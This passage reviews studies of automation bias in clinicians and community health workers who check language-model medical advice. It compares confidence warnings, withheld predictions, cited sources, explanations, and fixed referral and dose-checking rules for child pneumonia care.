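The evidence for this effect is not strong. At 95% accuracy, each person saw only two errors of this kind, so missing one halved that person's score. A larger experiment in the same paper, with 587 people and algorithms that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, found only a downward trend that could be due to chance. Any effect may be limited to very reliable systems.

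The algorithm's omissions were a problem at every level of accuracy. When an image contained a T that the algorithm had not marked, people found it less than 70% of the time, and less often than people who had no algorithm. The missing box seems to have discouraged them from searching.

The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) seem to have lost their vigilance quickly. They did a series of tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. After a task in which the agent had visibly failed, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small and come from a different profession, but they fit what one regular AI user said in an earlier interview for the study: "Once I know it is doing a good job,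 then I become mindless."

Checking less is often reasonable when errors are rare. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a paper on automation, describes a general finding that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability would justify. A reviewer who checks everything carefully will spend most of that time on correct answers. The table below shows how quickly the benefit of checking falls as errors become rarer. It starts from the error rate and the roughly one-third catch rate in Biro's experiment, and the last two rows use invented error rates.

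| Replies with an error | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 replies | Replies read for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (Biro's experiment) | One third | 148 | 14 |
| 7% (GPT-4 drafts) | One third | 47 | 43 |
| 1% | One third | 7 | 300 |
| 1% | One tenth | 9 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the reviewer has become much less careful, yet far fewer errors reach patients than in the first two rows because the model is better. The reviewer would stop only one error in every thousand replies, so nearly all of the patients' protection would come from the model's accuracy. If a child with ketoacidosis received one of the ten faulty replies, the reviewer would have a one in ten chance of noticing the error.

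## Colour-coded warnings and withheld answers

Software might make rare errors easier to catch by showing reviewers which answers to doubt. A doctor who has to find ten faulty replies among a thousand will probably skim them. If a program picked out fifty replies that included most of the faulty ones, the doctor could read those with care. Two trials have tested this idea. In one, doctors saw a coloured warning beside each of a language model's recommendations. In the other, the software hid the predictions most likely to mislead and left those decisions to the clinician.

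### A traffic light from three models

Qazi's team ran the first trial in Pakistan and posted the results in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial largely followed the design of the team's earlier one, with six vignettes and doctors trained in using language models. The six recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time three of them contained planted errors for all 72 doctors, not just half.

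One group saw the recommendations alone. For the other group, the panel also displayed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and below that a percentage rating for the particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

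- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the datasets
- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%, which requires all three models to be completely confident

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If the three models give ratings of 90%, 85% and 50%, the average is 75% and the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 60% average 85%, so the light is orange even though one rating is far below 80%. When two ratings are 100%, the third has to be below 40% to turn the light red, or below 70% if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Using the lowest rating instead of the average would make the light more sensitive but cause more false alarms.

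The formula also compares two different quantities. ChatGPT's usual accuracy is a count of right answers, while the ratings are the models' own estimates, which may be consistently too high. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also generated the original recommendations, so it was rating its own output except for the planted errors.

### A gain of 7.6 points

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or quite large. The scoring rules again gave most weight to the leading diagnosis, according to the copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026), so most of the gain probably came from doctors naming the right disease more often.

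In the team's previous trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors in three of six cases lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. The warnings may have recovered about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the later trial used different doctors and recommendations from a newer model.

If the warnings made no difference when the recommendation was sound, the gain on the three flawed cases would be about 15 points. It could be larger if the warnings made some doctors reject good advice and lose points on the sound cases. The trial's abstract gives only one overall difference for sound and flawed cases combined, so it is unclear whether the doctors became better at telling good advice from bad or just more cautious.

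The trial also cannot show which part of the warning helped, because everyone in the treated group saw both parts. The accuracy figure is the same for every recommendation, so on its own it could only make doctors more or less cautious in general. The light changes from case to case, so it could in principle raise the resistance rate without lowering the adoption rate. If most of the benefit came from the light, that would be the more useful finding, because it would mean software can supply some of the judgement the reviewer lacks.

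### Green lights on wrong advice

The light fails when the checking models make the same mistake as the model they are checking. They then rate the wrong advice highly, and the light turns orange or green. This gives a doctor who might have hesitated a reason to accept the advice. The researchers kept a standard caution on screen even when the light was green, but a caution that appears with every answer is easy to ignore.

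The registration lists the effect of the different colours as a secondary question. The abstract gives no results by colour and no indication of whether any planted error received an orange or green light. Even a full breakdown would be based on only three errors, however many doctors saw them.

Planted errors are also an easy test for the checking models. Researchers wrote them, so the models were not especially likely to make the same errors, and any model that could diagnose the case itself had a good chance of noticing them. In a clinic the errors come from the model that wrote the advice, and other models are likely to make many of the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option substantially more often than the one-third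 of the time expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better models may be less useful for checking one another, even though they make fewer mistakes.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in medicine in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). They put 200 written radiology questions to four groups of three models and took a majority vote in each group. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions. When the models could consult an article from a radiology reference site, the figure was 6.5%.

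Those percentages are large relative to the number of errors. One group of large open models (Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1) got 29 of the 200 questions wrong, and the three models were unanimous on 14 of those. With the reference material, the group got 26 wrong but was unanimous on 18, perhaps because all three models had read the same text. A warning based on disagreement would have missed more than two thirds of those 26 errors. These models are well behind the current best, and they were answering questions rather than rating someone else's answer, so the figures may not apply to the traffic light.

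Confidence was not much help in spotting errors either. Wind and colleagues measured it by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. On a scale where 100 means every answer was the same, models averaged 94.9 when they were right and 87.8 when they had chosen an answer that could seriously harm a patient. All 34 models got the same question about a child's diagnosis wrong, and 33 chose an answer that a radiologist had labelled high-risk.

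Asking one model several times has the same weakness. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model answer medical exam questions eight times each. On 746 questions it gave the same answer all eight times, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then had the model look for evidence against its own answer and reconsider. Across their tests, it dropped more of its wrong unanimous answers (14% to 27%) than its right ones (3% to 6%), but it kept most of the wrong ones.

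*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that two models may give the same answer for largely different reasons, in which case neither really confirms the other. It recommends checking that models agree on both the answer and the clinical findings behind it.

When community health workers use these models, the most common shared error may come from the worker's own note. If the worker counts 52 breaths a minute but types 32, every model will classify the girl's breathing as normal with high confidence. No checking model will flag that the advice ignores a convulsion if nobody recorded it. The vignettes in Qazi's trial gave the history, examination and first laboratory results in full, so such errors were unlikely there, but the Kano workers' incomplete notes suggest that they would be common in practice.

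### Hiding predictions from hospital clinicians

A more drastic approach is to withhold doubtful answers. Researchers call this selective prediction or deferral. They mostly evaluate it in simulations, which assume that when the software declines to answer, people decide exactly as they would have without it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how users actually respond.

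*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians treated written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), any combination of these, or none. Each condition had one standard treatment, so clinicians made three separate decisions per patient: whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

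The AI, which was not a language model, combined one model that read chest X-rays with another that used laboratory results, vital signs and other data. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 for each condition.

Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, the software replaced the marked scores with a message that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should decide for themselves.

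The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the prediction as harmful.

| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed in patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. When the AI was wrong about a patient who had a condition, it had given a falsely reassuring low score. Clinicians who saw the deferral message instead of that score still missed treatments as often as those who saw the score, and significantly more often than clinicians without any AI.

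Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of an AI score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check on their understanding. Alternatively, the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily, so clinicians gave less thought to the one without. A community health worker could react in the same way to an app that advises on a child's cough and fever but leaves the worker to assess the convulsion.

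The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could account for some of the later mistakes. The comparison between shown and withheld predictions does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random. But they tested each group only against the cases without AI, so it is uncertain whether the 55% is really better than the 50%. The gap between 55% and 62% could also be due to chance.

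The researchers had also chosen diagnostic accuracy, not treatment, as their main outcome in advance, and those results were more favourable. Clinicians' diagnoses were right 63% of the time without the AI, 53% with harmful predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when the software withheld its predictions, but that increase was not significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites the study as evidence that clinicians miss more diagnoses as well as treatments when a model abstains, but the data do not establish the increase in missed diagnoses. The rise in missed treatments is concerning because undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients, but the finding needs to be replicated.

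### Physicians and clinicians with shorter training

The study included 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than physicians and typically work under their supervision.

| | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, no AI | 62% | 66% |
| Right decisions, harmful predictions shown | 52% | 48% |
| Right decisions, harmful predictions withheld | 54% | 61% |
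| Missed treatments, no AI | 32% | 31% |
| Missed treatments, harmful predictions shown | 40% | 43% |
| Missed treatments, harmful predictions withheld | 43% | 41% |

Harmful predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among clinicians with shorter training and by 10 among physicians. Withholding the predictions recovered 13 of the 18 points for the less-trained clinicians but only 2 of the 10 for the physicians. Missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 points in both groups. If these differences are real, less-trained clinicians stand to gain more than physicians from software that withholds its wrong predictions.

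The differences between subgroups may not be real. Jabbour and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and ran no significance tests because they considered the study too small for formal comparisons. The 48% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, for example, has a confidence interval from 31% to 66%.

The two groups were about equally accurate without the AI, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the larger drop among those with shorter training. The researchers suggest that people who usually work under supervision may be less confident in their own judgement or more inclined to agree with someone else's diagnosis. Community health workers also work under supervision, so the same could be true of them, even with illnesses they know well.

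Otherwise the study's setting has little in common with a village clinic. Nearly all of these clinicians practised hospital medicine and treated such patients regularly, so when the software left a decision to them, they usually knew the options. The study does not estimate what happens when the software leaves the decision to someone who has never learned to recognise the disease.

Another exploratory comparison is less encouraging for clinics new to AI. Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher when predictions were withheld than when there was no AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their familiarity with AI may not explain the smaller increase.

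### Detectors that do not know the answer

In this study the researchers used each patient's diagnosis to decide which predictions the software would withhold, so it did not have to detect errors itself. At least four physicians had reviewed the records to establish each diagnosis. To make the system less perfect, the researchers also had it withhold a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld. This was a sensible way to isolate how people react when a prediction is withheld, but no clinic has the diagnosis in advance, so a real detector would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

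Wang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much worse it could be. Their system challenged the model's unanimous answers and also checked whether the eight explanations behind each one supported each other. It then answered only when its combined score was high enough to keep the error rate below a set limit. It answered between 55% and 60% of the questions on which the model had been unanimous, and 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% before.

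At those rates, the system would withhold about 300 to 330 of the 746 unanimous answers. It would stop about 60 of the 100 wrong answers and let through the other 40 or so. Roughly 80% of the withheld answers would be right, compared with 11% in the hospital study. With more data for setting the threshold, the system answered nine in ten questions, but a system that withholds less has fewer chances to stop a mistake. This was a small model, and a larger one might recognise its own errors better. Still, *OmniMed-Jev* cites two studies which found that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically.

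When the AI's predictions were mostly right, they raised the hospital clinicians' accuracy from 76% to 81%, or to 83% in the group for whom the software withheld harmful predictions. A detector that withheld many correct predictions would reduce that gain.

Workers who know that the software hides anything doubtful may also reasonably assume that a visible answer has passed a check. In the hospital study this would have done little harm, because about nine in ten of the visible predictions were right even in cases where the software withheld something. A weaker detector would let more errors through, and showing them would imply that they were correct, much as a green light would.

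### Returning the decision to the worker

Even if software detected and withheld every wrong answer, a less-trained worker would still make many wrong decisions. The worker in the invented example at the start was right half the time unaided, but for only 17.5% of the patients who received wrong advice. If the software withheld that advice and the worker decided as if there were no AI, the figure would rise to 50%. Half of these patients would still get the wrong decision, and more would if the cases the model gets wrong also tend to be harder for the worker, or if workers treat a withheld answer as reassurance. For the doctor in the same example, the share of correct decisions in these cases would rise from 52% to 80%.

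A warning helps most when the reviewer can act on it. A worker with a dosing chart can look up the right dose when a red light appears beside 500 milligrams of paracetamol. But the light doesn't show what is missing from a page of sound advice that omits the patient's convulsion, so a worker who doesn't know the danger signs may reread the page and carry on.

For such a worker, the message has to include a next step, such as counting the breaths again, phoning the supervising doctor, or referring the child that day, rather than leaving the decision to the worker. Neither trial tested messages like these. Qazi's doctors and the hospital clinicians had to settle each case themselves, and the researchers did not measure referrals to someone better qualified.

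Referring every doubtful case would be expensive. Suppose a model gives wrong advice to 100 of 1,000 patients. A detector about as good as the one built by Wang and colleagues would catch 60 of the wrong answers and flag four right answers for each one caught, for a total of 300 flagged patients. If every flag meant a referral, 240 families would make the journey although the model had been right, and 40 patients with wrong advice would get no flag. A phone call or a second count of the breaths costs far less, so it makes sense to try those first and keep automatic referral for findings that are dangerous in themselves. If a rule required referral whenever the worker recorded a convulsion, the girl would be referred even if all three checking models gave high confidence scores to the advice to keep her at home.

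## Sources and explanations as aids to judging an answer

A worker who cannot tell whether an answer is right might still be able to check what supports it. If the answer includes the guideline passage it is based on, the worker can check whether the passage matches the advice. If the answer includes the model's reasoning, the worker can look for a step that does not follow. Both checks seem to require careful reading more than medical knowledge.

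### Physicians who rated the sources

Chanda and colleagues studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, all but three of whom had finished specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, the physician saw the answer chosen by a language model, Llama-4 Scout, along with up to five passages that the software had retrieved from European guidelines and a textbook. The physician rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the model's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers told the physicians to judge this support separately from whether the answer seemed correct.

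Physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers with sources. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Nobody saw the model's answers without sources, so the study cannot show how much the sources contributed to the gain.

Physicians who differed in their opinion of the sources also differed greatly in how they used the answers. The last row of the table follows from other figures in the paper.

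| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions: model right | 522 of 568 (92%) | 122 of 168 (73%) |

The first two rows show the adoption and resistance rates, split by whether a source seemed to support the model's answer. Physicians gave up a right answer in only 2 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model, but in 15 of 23 (65%) when one did. With apparent support, they switched in 77% of the cases where switching was right. Once they had decided that a source supported the answer, they did little more to separate good advice from bad.

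The resistance figures cover only 48 decisions. Their confidence intervals are 17% to 53% when the sources appeared to support the answer and 79% to 100% when they did not, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because physicians rated the sources after seeing the model's answer. Those already inclined to accept it may have read a vague passage more generously than those who were sure of a different answer. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

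### How many errors the source check found

The same counts show how well physicians could identify the model's errors by judging its sources. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician found no supporting source in half of those (46). Physicians also found no supporting source for 122 of the 644 right answers. If a clinic sent every answer without a supporting source to a senior colleague, it would send on 23% of all answers and catch half of the errors, with between two and three false alarms for each error caught. Wang and colleagues' automatic detector would catch a slightly larger share of errors but raise more false alarms.

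These physicians had nobody to consult and had to choose an answer. In the 92 cases where the model's advice was wrong, they were right in 48 before seeing it and in 31, about a third, afterwards. The American doctors who reviewed drafted messages also corrected about a third of the faulty ones, though they had no sources to read.

The dermatology study tested the check under favourable conditions. The researchers used only questions for which the software classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which was less than half of the set. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and physicians could not change an answer until they had rated every passage. Few people would read sources so thoroughly in a busy clinic. Chanda and colleagues suggest that future systems require an explicit check before a user revises an answer, but the physicians in their study had just completed such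 a check when they abandoned those 15 right answers.

The average gain was similar at every level of experience. The paper does not report the resistance rate by experience level, and it included only three doctors still in specialist training, too few for a useful comparison.

### True passages behind wrong answers

A source can be real, accurate and about the right disease and still not show that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think such a source may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

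One of their sample questions concerns two types of rosacea, a skin disease of the face. One type causes pimples, while the other mainly causes flushing and visible blood vessels. Suppose a model picks the wrong type and cites a textbook passage saying that rosacea reddens the centre of the face. The passage is true and concerns the patient's disease, but it fits both types, so it doesn't show which one the patient has. To recognise this, the reader has to know that pimples distinguish the two types and notice that the passage doesn't mention them.

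The same could happen with the fourteen-month-old girl from the invented case. The model's answer is that 52 breaths a minute is normal for a toddler with a fever, and it cites a paediatrics textbook passage on how fever makes children breathe faster. The passage is correct, and a worker who does not know the threshold of 40 may take it as confirmation. A careful worker could still check whether the passage gives a number for a child of this age. It doesn't, so it does not support the reassurance. Supervisors could probably teach workers to make this check, which is a much narrower task than judging the whole reply.

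Retrieved excerpts can also leave out important details. For example, a guideline might recommend 500 milligrams of paracetamol under the heading "adults". If the software shows that sentence without the heading, the excerpt could match the model's advice for a child word for word, and a health worker could not find the error by reading the excerpt more carefully.

Sources are least useful for catching omissions. If a reply covers the girl's cough and fever but never mentions her convulsion, every sentence can still have a sound citation. The dermatology study could not test this, because all its questions were multiple choice and a wrong answer was always visible on the screen.

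People without expertise may also trust an answer because it has a citation, before they read the source. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The ASHAs in Rajasthan may have treated stories about other ASHAs as a similar kind of source. They followed nearly all of the wrong answers that came with a story about an invented fellow ASHA. One of them told Wadhwa and colleagues that she had not known what to do, but if another ASHA did it, "I believe it must be right".

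### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Explanations might avoid some of these problems, because a reader can follow the argument from the patient's symptoms to the conclusion. Xu and colleagues found that a model's explanations made laypeople more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, but those explanations were brief and the readers had no medical training.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) tested longer explanations on specialists. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and asked them to diagnose each case in their own words. Each case included a few sentences about the patient and one or two scans. One group worked without a model. The other three groups each saw advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with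 a short comment on each, or a step-by-step account of how the model had reached one diagnosis.

| GPT-4's advice | Model right | Gain over no model, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

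The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. For the list, the column counts only the first diagnosis.

Radiologists did best with the step-by-step explanations, scoring 9.7 points higher than with the list and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Their figures on wrong advice support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with a full explanation as with almost none.

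Part of the benefit came from the model being right more often. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step version correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list put another kind of cancer first and did not include melanoma, so a radiologist who copied the model's answer from it would have been wrong.

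Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still performed best. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the format made no significant difference. Radiologists were right on 94% of those cases with the step-by-step version and 96% with the list. This comparison leaves out many of the cases where the model's help mattered most, so it does not prove that the format is unimportant.

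The result for the list is a useful warning, because a list of possibilities seems likely to encourage thinking. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so physicians stop considering anything else. The wrong diagnoses at the top may also have been unusually plausible, since GPT-4 failed on more cases in this format than in the others, and some of those cases were different.

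The pattern was much the same for general and specialised radiologists. The 57 who practised general radiology did significantly better with the step-by-step explanations than with the list. They also did better with them than with the diagnosis alone, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. For specialists, the researchers counted only cases in their own field. The step-by-step explanations added 13 points over working without a model, the diagnosis alone added about 8 and the list about 4, and only the first gain was statistically significant. The two groups overlap, because radiologists could name more than one field, and they were scored on different cases. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether explanations help most when the user knows least. Even the general radiologists were fully trained specialists compared with the staff of a village clinic.

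### What Indian workers thought of a pneumonia app

Research on explanations for community health workers is at a much earlier stage. It consists mainly of interviews, which record what workers thought of a tool but don't measure how many of its errors they caught.

Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, interviewed 21 ASHAs in rural Uttar Pradesh by telephone. Each had first watched a short video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone camera and an app diagnoses pneumonia. The narrator mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes. None of the ASHAs could say what artificial intelligence was, but many had a reasonable theory of how the app worked. Nine thought it looked for visible symptoms, such as how the baby was breathing, and ten compared its method with their own.

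They were less realistic about its limits. Several assumed that an app able to detect pneumonia could also detect other conditions, from diarrhoea to cancer. A worker who believes this has no reason to be more careful when using a tool outside the subjects it handles well.

Seventeen of the 21 ASHAs said that they would trust the app, and six said they would defer to it if it contradicted their own diagnosis. Fifteen expected their training and experience to tell them when it was wrong, and only one considered that she might not notice. *We Are Tired of Explaining* summarises the study as finding that ASHAs often thought AI infallible. That slightly overstates the finding, since most of these women accepted that the app could make mistakes.

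The Rajasthan experiment gives some reason to doubt that confidence. The ASHAs in it followed 60% of the wrong answers, although one experienced ASHA said that if a bot gave a wrong instruction on such familiar subjects, "I would catch it and not follow it". ASHAs with more experience and education seemed to follow fewer wrong answers, but the difference could be due to chance.

Twelve of the 21 workers said they would run the app again if they suspected a mistake, and some would repeat the test until it gave the diagnosis they believed. Running the app again may help if the photograph was blurred, but not if the app makes the same mistake every time. A worker who repeats the test until it matches her own diagnosis also loses the app's help when that diagnosis is wrong. Okolo and colleagues suspect that many workers would not challenge the app at all.

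Some of the other plans were safer. Ten workers said that if a child was seriously ill, they would stop troubleshooting and go to the hospital, whatever the app was doing.

### Explanations that workers misread

Three years later, much of the same team tested whether explanations would help. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave 35 health workers in the same region a mock-up of an app for diagnosing jaundice, a yellowing of the skin that is common in newborns. The workers photographed a doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The app displayed a preset diagnosis and two visual explanations based on LIME and SHAP, standard methods for marking the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

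All 35 workers struggled with the explanations. Most thought the marked areas showed where the baby had jaundice, when they were meant to show which parts had led the app to its conclusion. When asked why a foot was unmarked, one worker said that the foot had less jaundice. Like the others, she knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but she relied on the picture instead.

Workers also misread details of the explanations. Only one worker could use the colour bar that served as a key. Another thought a grey patch over the baby's face meant dark skin. One explanation showed the same baby three times to present the evidence for mild, moderate and severe jaundice. Some workers thought the pictures showed a single illness getting worse or several different babies. When the researchers added "95% confidence", one worker read the 95 as a body temperature.

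The researchers repeatedly simplified the display during the interviews. The version that worked best circled parts of the body, without colours, and included a sentence saying that these parts had contributed more to the prediction. A few workers came close to the intended meaning. One explained that the stomach, feet, chest and shoulders were "playing a larger role" in the diagnosis. Most still read the circles as symptoms. Written explanations from a language model would avoid the colour bars but might not solve the problem, because these workers seldom read any text beyond the diagnosis unless the interviewer asked them to.

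The explanations also made workers trust the app more, even though the workers had misunderstood them. When an explanation conflicted with what they expected, they tended to doubt their own knowledge of jaundice. "A machine can never be wrong," said one, and others compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, which people use without expecting an explanation. Every doll was yellow and every diagnosis was jaundice, so the study does not show how workers would have responded to a false alarm or a missed case. But workers who trust a tool more because of a picture they have misread are ill-equipped to reject either kind of error.

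Nearly all the workers still wanted explanations, hoping to learn from them and to convince families who might otherwise ignore a diagnosis. Both uses are good when the app is right, but when it is wrong, a persuasive picture helps the worker convince parents of a wrong diagnosis.

One worker reached a safer understanding by accident. The Hindi word the researchers used for "predicted" can also mean "prophecy", and she took it to mean that the app's answer was uncertain and a doctor would make the real diagnosis. Her interpretation was a better guide to action than anything the workers got from the colour bars, although Okolo and colleagues treat it as a translation problem.

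A source that workers already use would probably help them more than an unfamiliar passage or diagram. In the Rajasthan experiment, where ASHAs rejected most of the wrong answers attributed to the health department, one said that the official tone reminded her of her training. A model could name the page of the worker's own manual that its advice relies on, or the row of the dosing chart for a 10-kilogram child, so that the worker checks it on paper instead of trusting an excerpt on the screen. No study described here has tested this. Workers who did check would fairly reliably catch a wrong dose, but not a missing referral.

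## Mandatory referral triggers and dose limits

A referral trigger is a fixed software rule that requires referral whenever the worker records a listed finding, regardless of the model's output or the worker's judgment. A dose limit is ordinary code that checks a proposed dose against the child's weight and rejects it if it falls outside a set range. Both can stop a model's error that nobody has noticed, but they depend on the worker entering the right facts.

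### The danger signs

Health authorities wrote lists of danger signs long before language models. WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) gives six for children aged 2 to 59 months with pneumonia:

- The child cannot drink or breastfeed.
- The child vomits everything.
- The child has had convulsions.
- The child is lethargic or unconscious.
- The child has stridor, a harsh noise when breathing in.
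- The child has too little oxygen in the blood, which a clip-on sensor can measure.

WHO and UNICEF also have a protocol for community health workers, called integrated community case management, which includes the first four signs and adds others that a worker can check with little equipment. One is chest indrawing, in which the lower chest wall pulls in as the child breathes in. Others are blood in the stool, swelling of both feet, and a red reading on the tape that measures the upper arm for malnutrition. The protocol also lists diarrhoea lasting 14 days, fever lasting 7 days, and a cough lasting two or three weeks, depending on the edition. Countries adapt the list to local conditions.

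The lists also change. WHO now suggests that workers in well-functioning programmes treat chest indrawing themselves, with amoxicillin and follow-up visits, if the child has no other danger sign. In three trials, this treatment failed 34% less often by day six than the usual first dose and referral. Deaths did not clearly differ, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. A programme that adopts the advice has to remove chest indrawing from its list of triggers, or the software will keep referring to hospital children the worker is now allowed to treat at home.

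### A trigger, step by step

For the fourteen-month-old girl in the invented case, a trigger could work like this:

1. Before the model produces any advice, the form asks about each danger sign in everyday words, such as "Has she gone stiff or had shaking she could not control?" The worker has to answer every question to continue.
2. The mother has described the girl going stiff and shaking, so the worker answers yes.
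3. Fixed code reads the answers. Its rule is that a single yes means referral today.
4. The screen shows the referral and any treatment to give before the journey. The worker can't close the case with a plan to keep the girl at home.
5. The model can help to write the referral note, but nothing it writes can cancel the referral.

The trigger now sends the girl to hospital even if the model ignores her convulsion or calls 52 breaths a minute normal. Withholding the model's answer would instead have left the worker to decide whether to refer her.

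The wording of the questions matters because a less-trained worker may fail to connect a box labelled "convulsions" with the mother's description. Asking the questions before the model replies prevents a reassuring reply from influencing the answers.

The rule still depends on the worker examining the child. A worker in a hurry can answer no to every question without doing an examination, and the code will process those answers as if they were true. The Kano workers' incomplete notes led to errors in their model's output in much the same way.

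### Checking a dose of amoxicillin

If the girl had not had a convulsion, the worker could have treated her pneumonia at home. WHO recommends at least 40 milligrams of amoxicillin per kilogram of body weight at each dose, twice a day for five days, or for three days in children whose only sign of pneumonia is fast breathing and who live where HIV is uncommon.

The worker weighs the girl and enters 10 kilograms. The code first checks that this weight is plausible for her age, which would catch an entry of 100. It then multiplies her weight by the minimum of 40 milligrams per kilogram to get a minimum dose of 400 milligrams. Amoxicillin for children often comes in 250-milligram tablets, so one tablet is too little. Two provide 500 milligrams, or 50 milligrams per kilogram.

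The recommendation sets a minimum but no maximum, so the programme's clinicians have to choose the maximum. If they chose 60 milligrams per kilogram (an invented figure), the code would accept anything from 400 to 600 milligrams for this girl. It would reject a single tablet, or 5,000 milligrams if the model added an extra zero. The code should also check the number of doses a day and the number of days, because the right dose would be too much if given four times a day.

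Even the official text needs checking before anyone turns it into code. In a footnote about costs, WHO calculates that a 10-kilogram child needs one tablet in the morning and one in the evening, and it uses the price of a 250-milligram tablet. This works out to 25 milligrams per kilogram per dose, well below the guideline's minimum. A developer who copied the footnote would build a check that approved an underdose, and a model that retrieved it could cite WHO to support the same underdose.

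A clinic without a scale can set the limit by age, but this is less precise. Suppose the rule is two tablets per dose for every child from one to five years old. The girl would get 50 milligrams per kilogram, but a four-year-old who weighs 18 kilograms would get only 28.

It is probably safer to have the code calculate the dose and not let the model write one at all. If the model writes the dose in free text, the software has to find it before checking it, and may miss or misread it.

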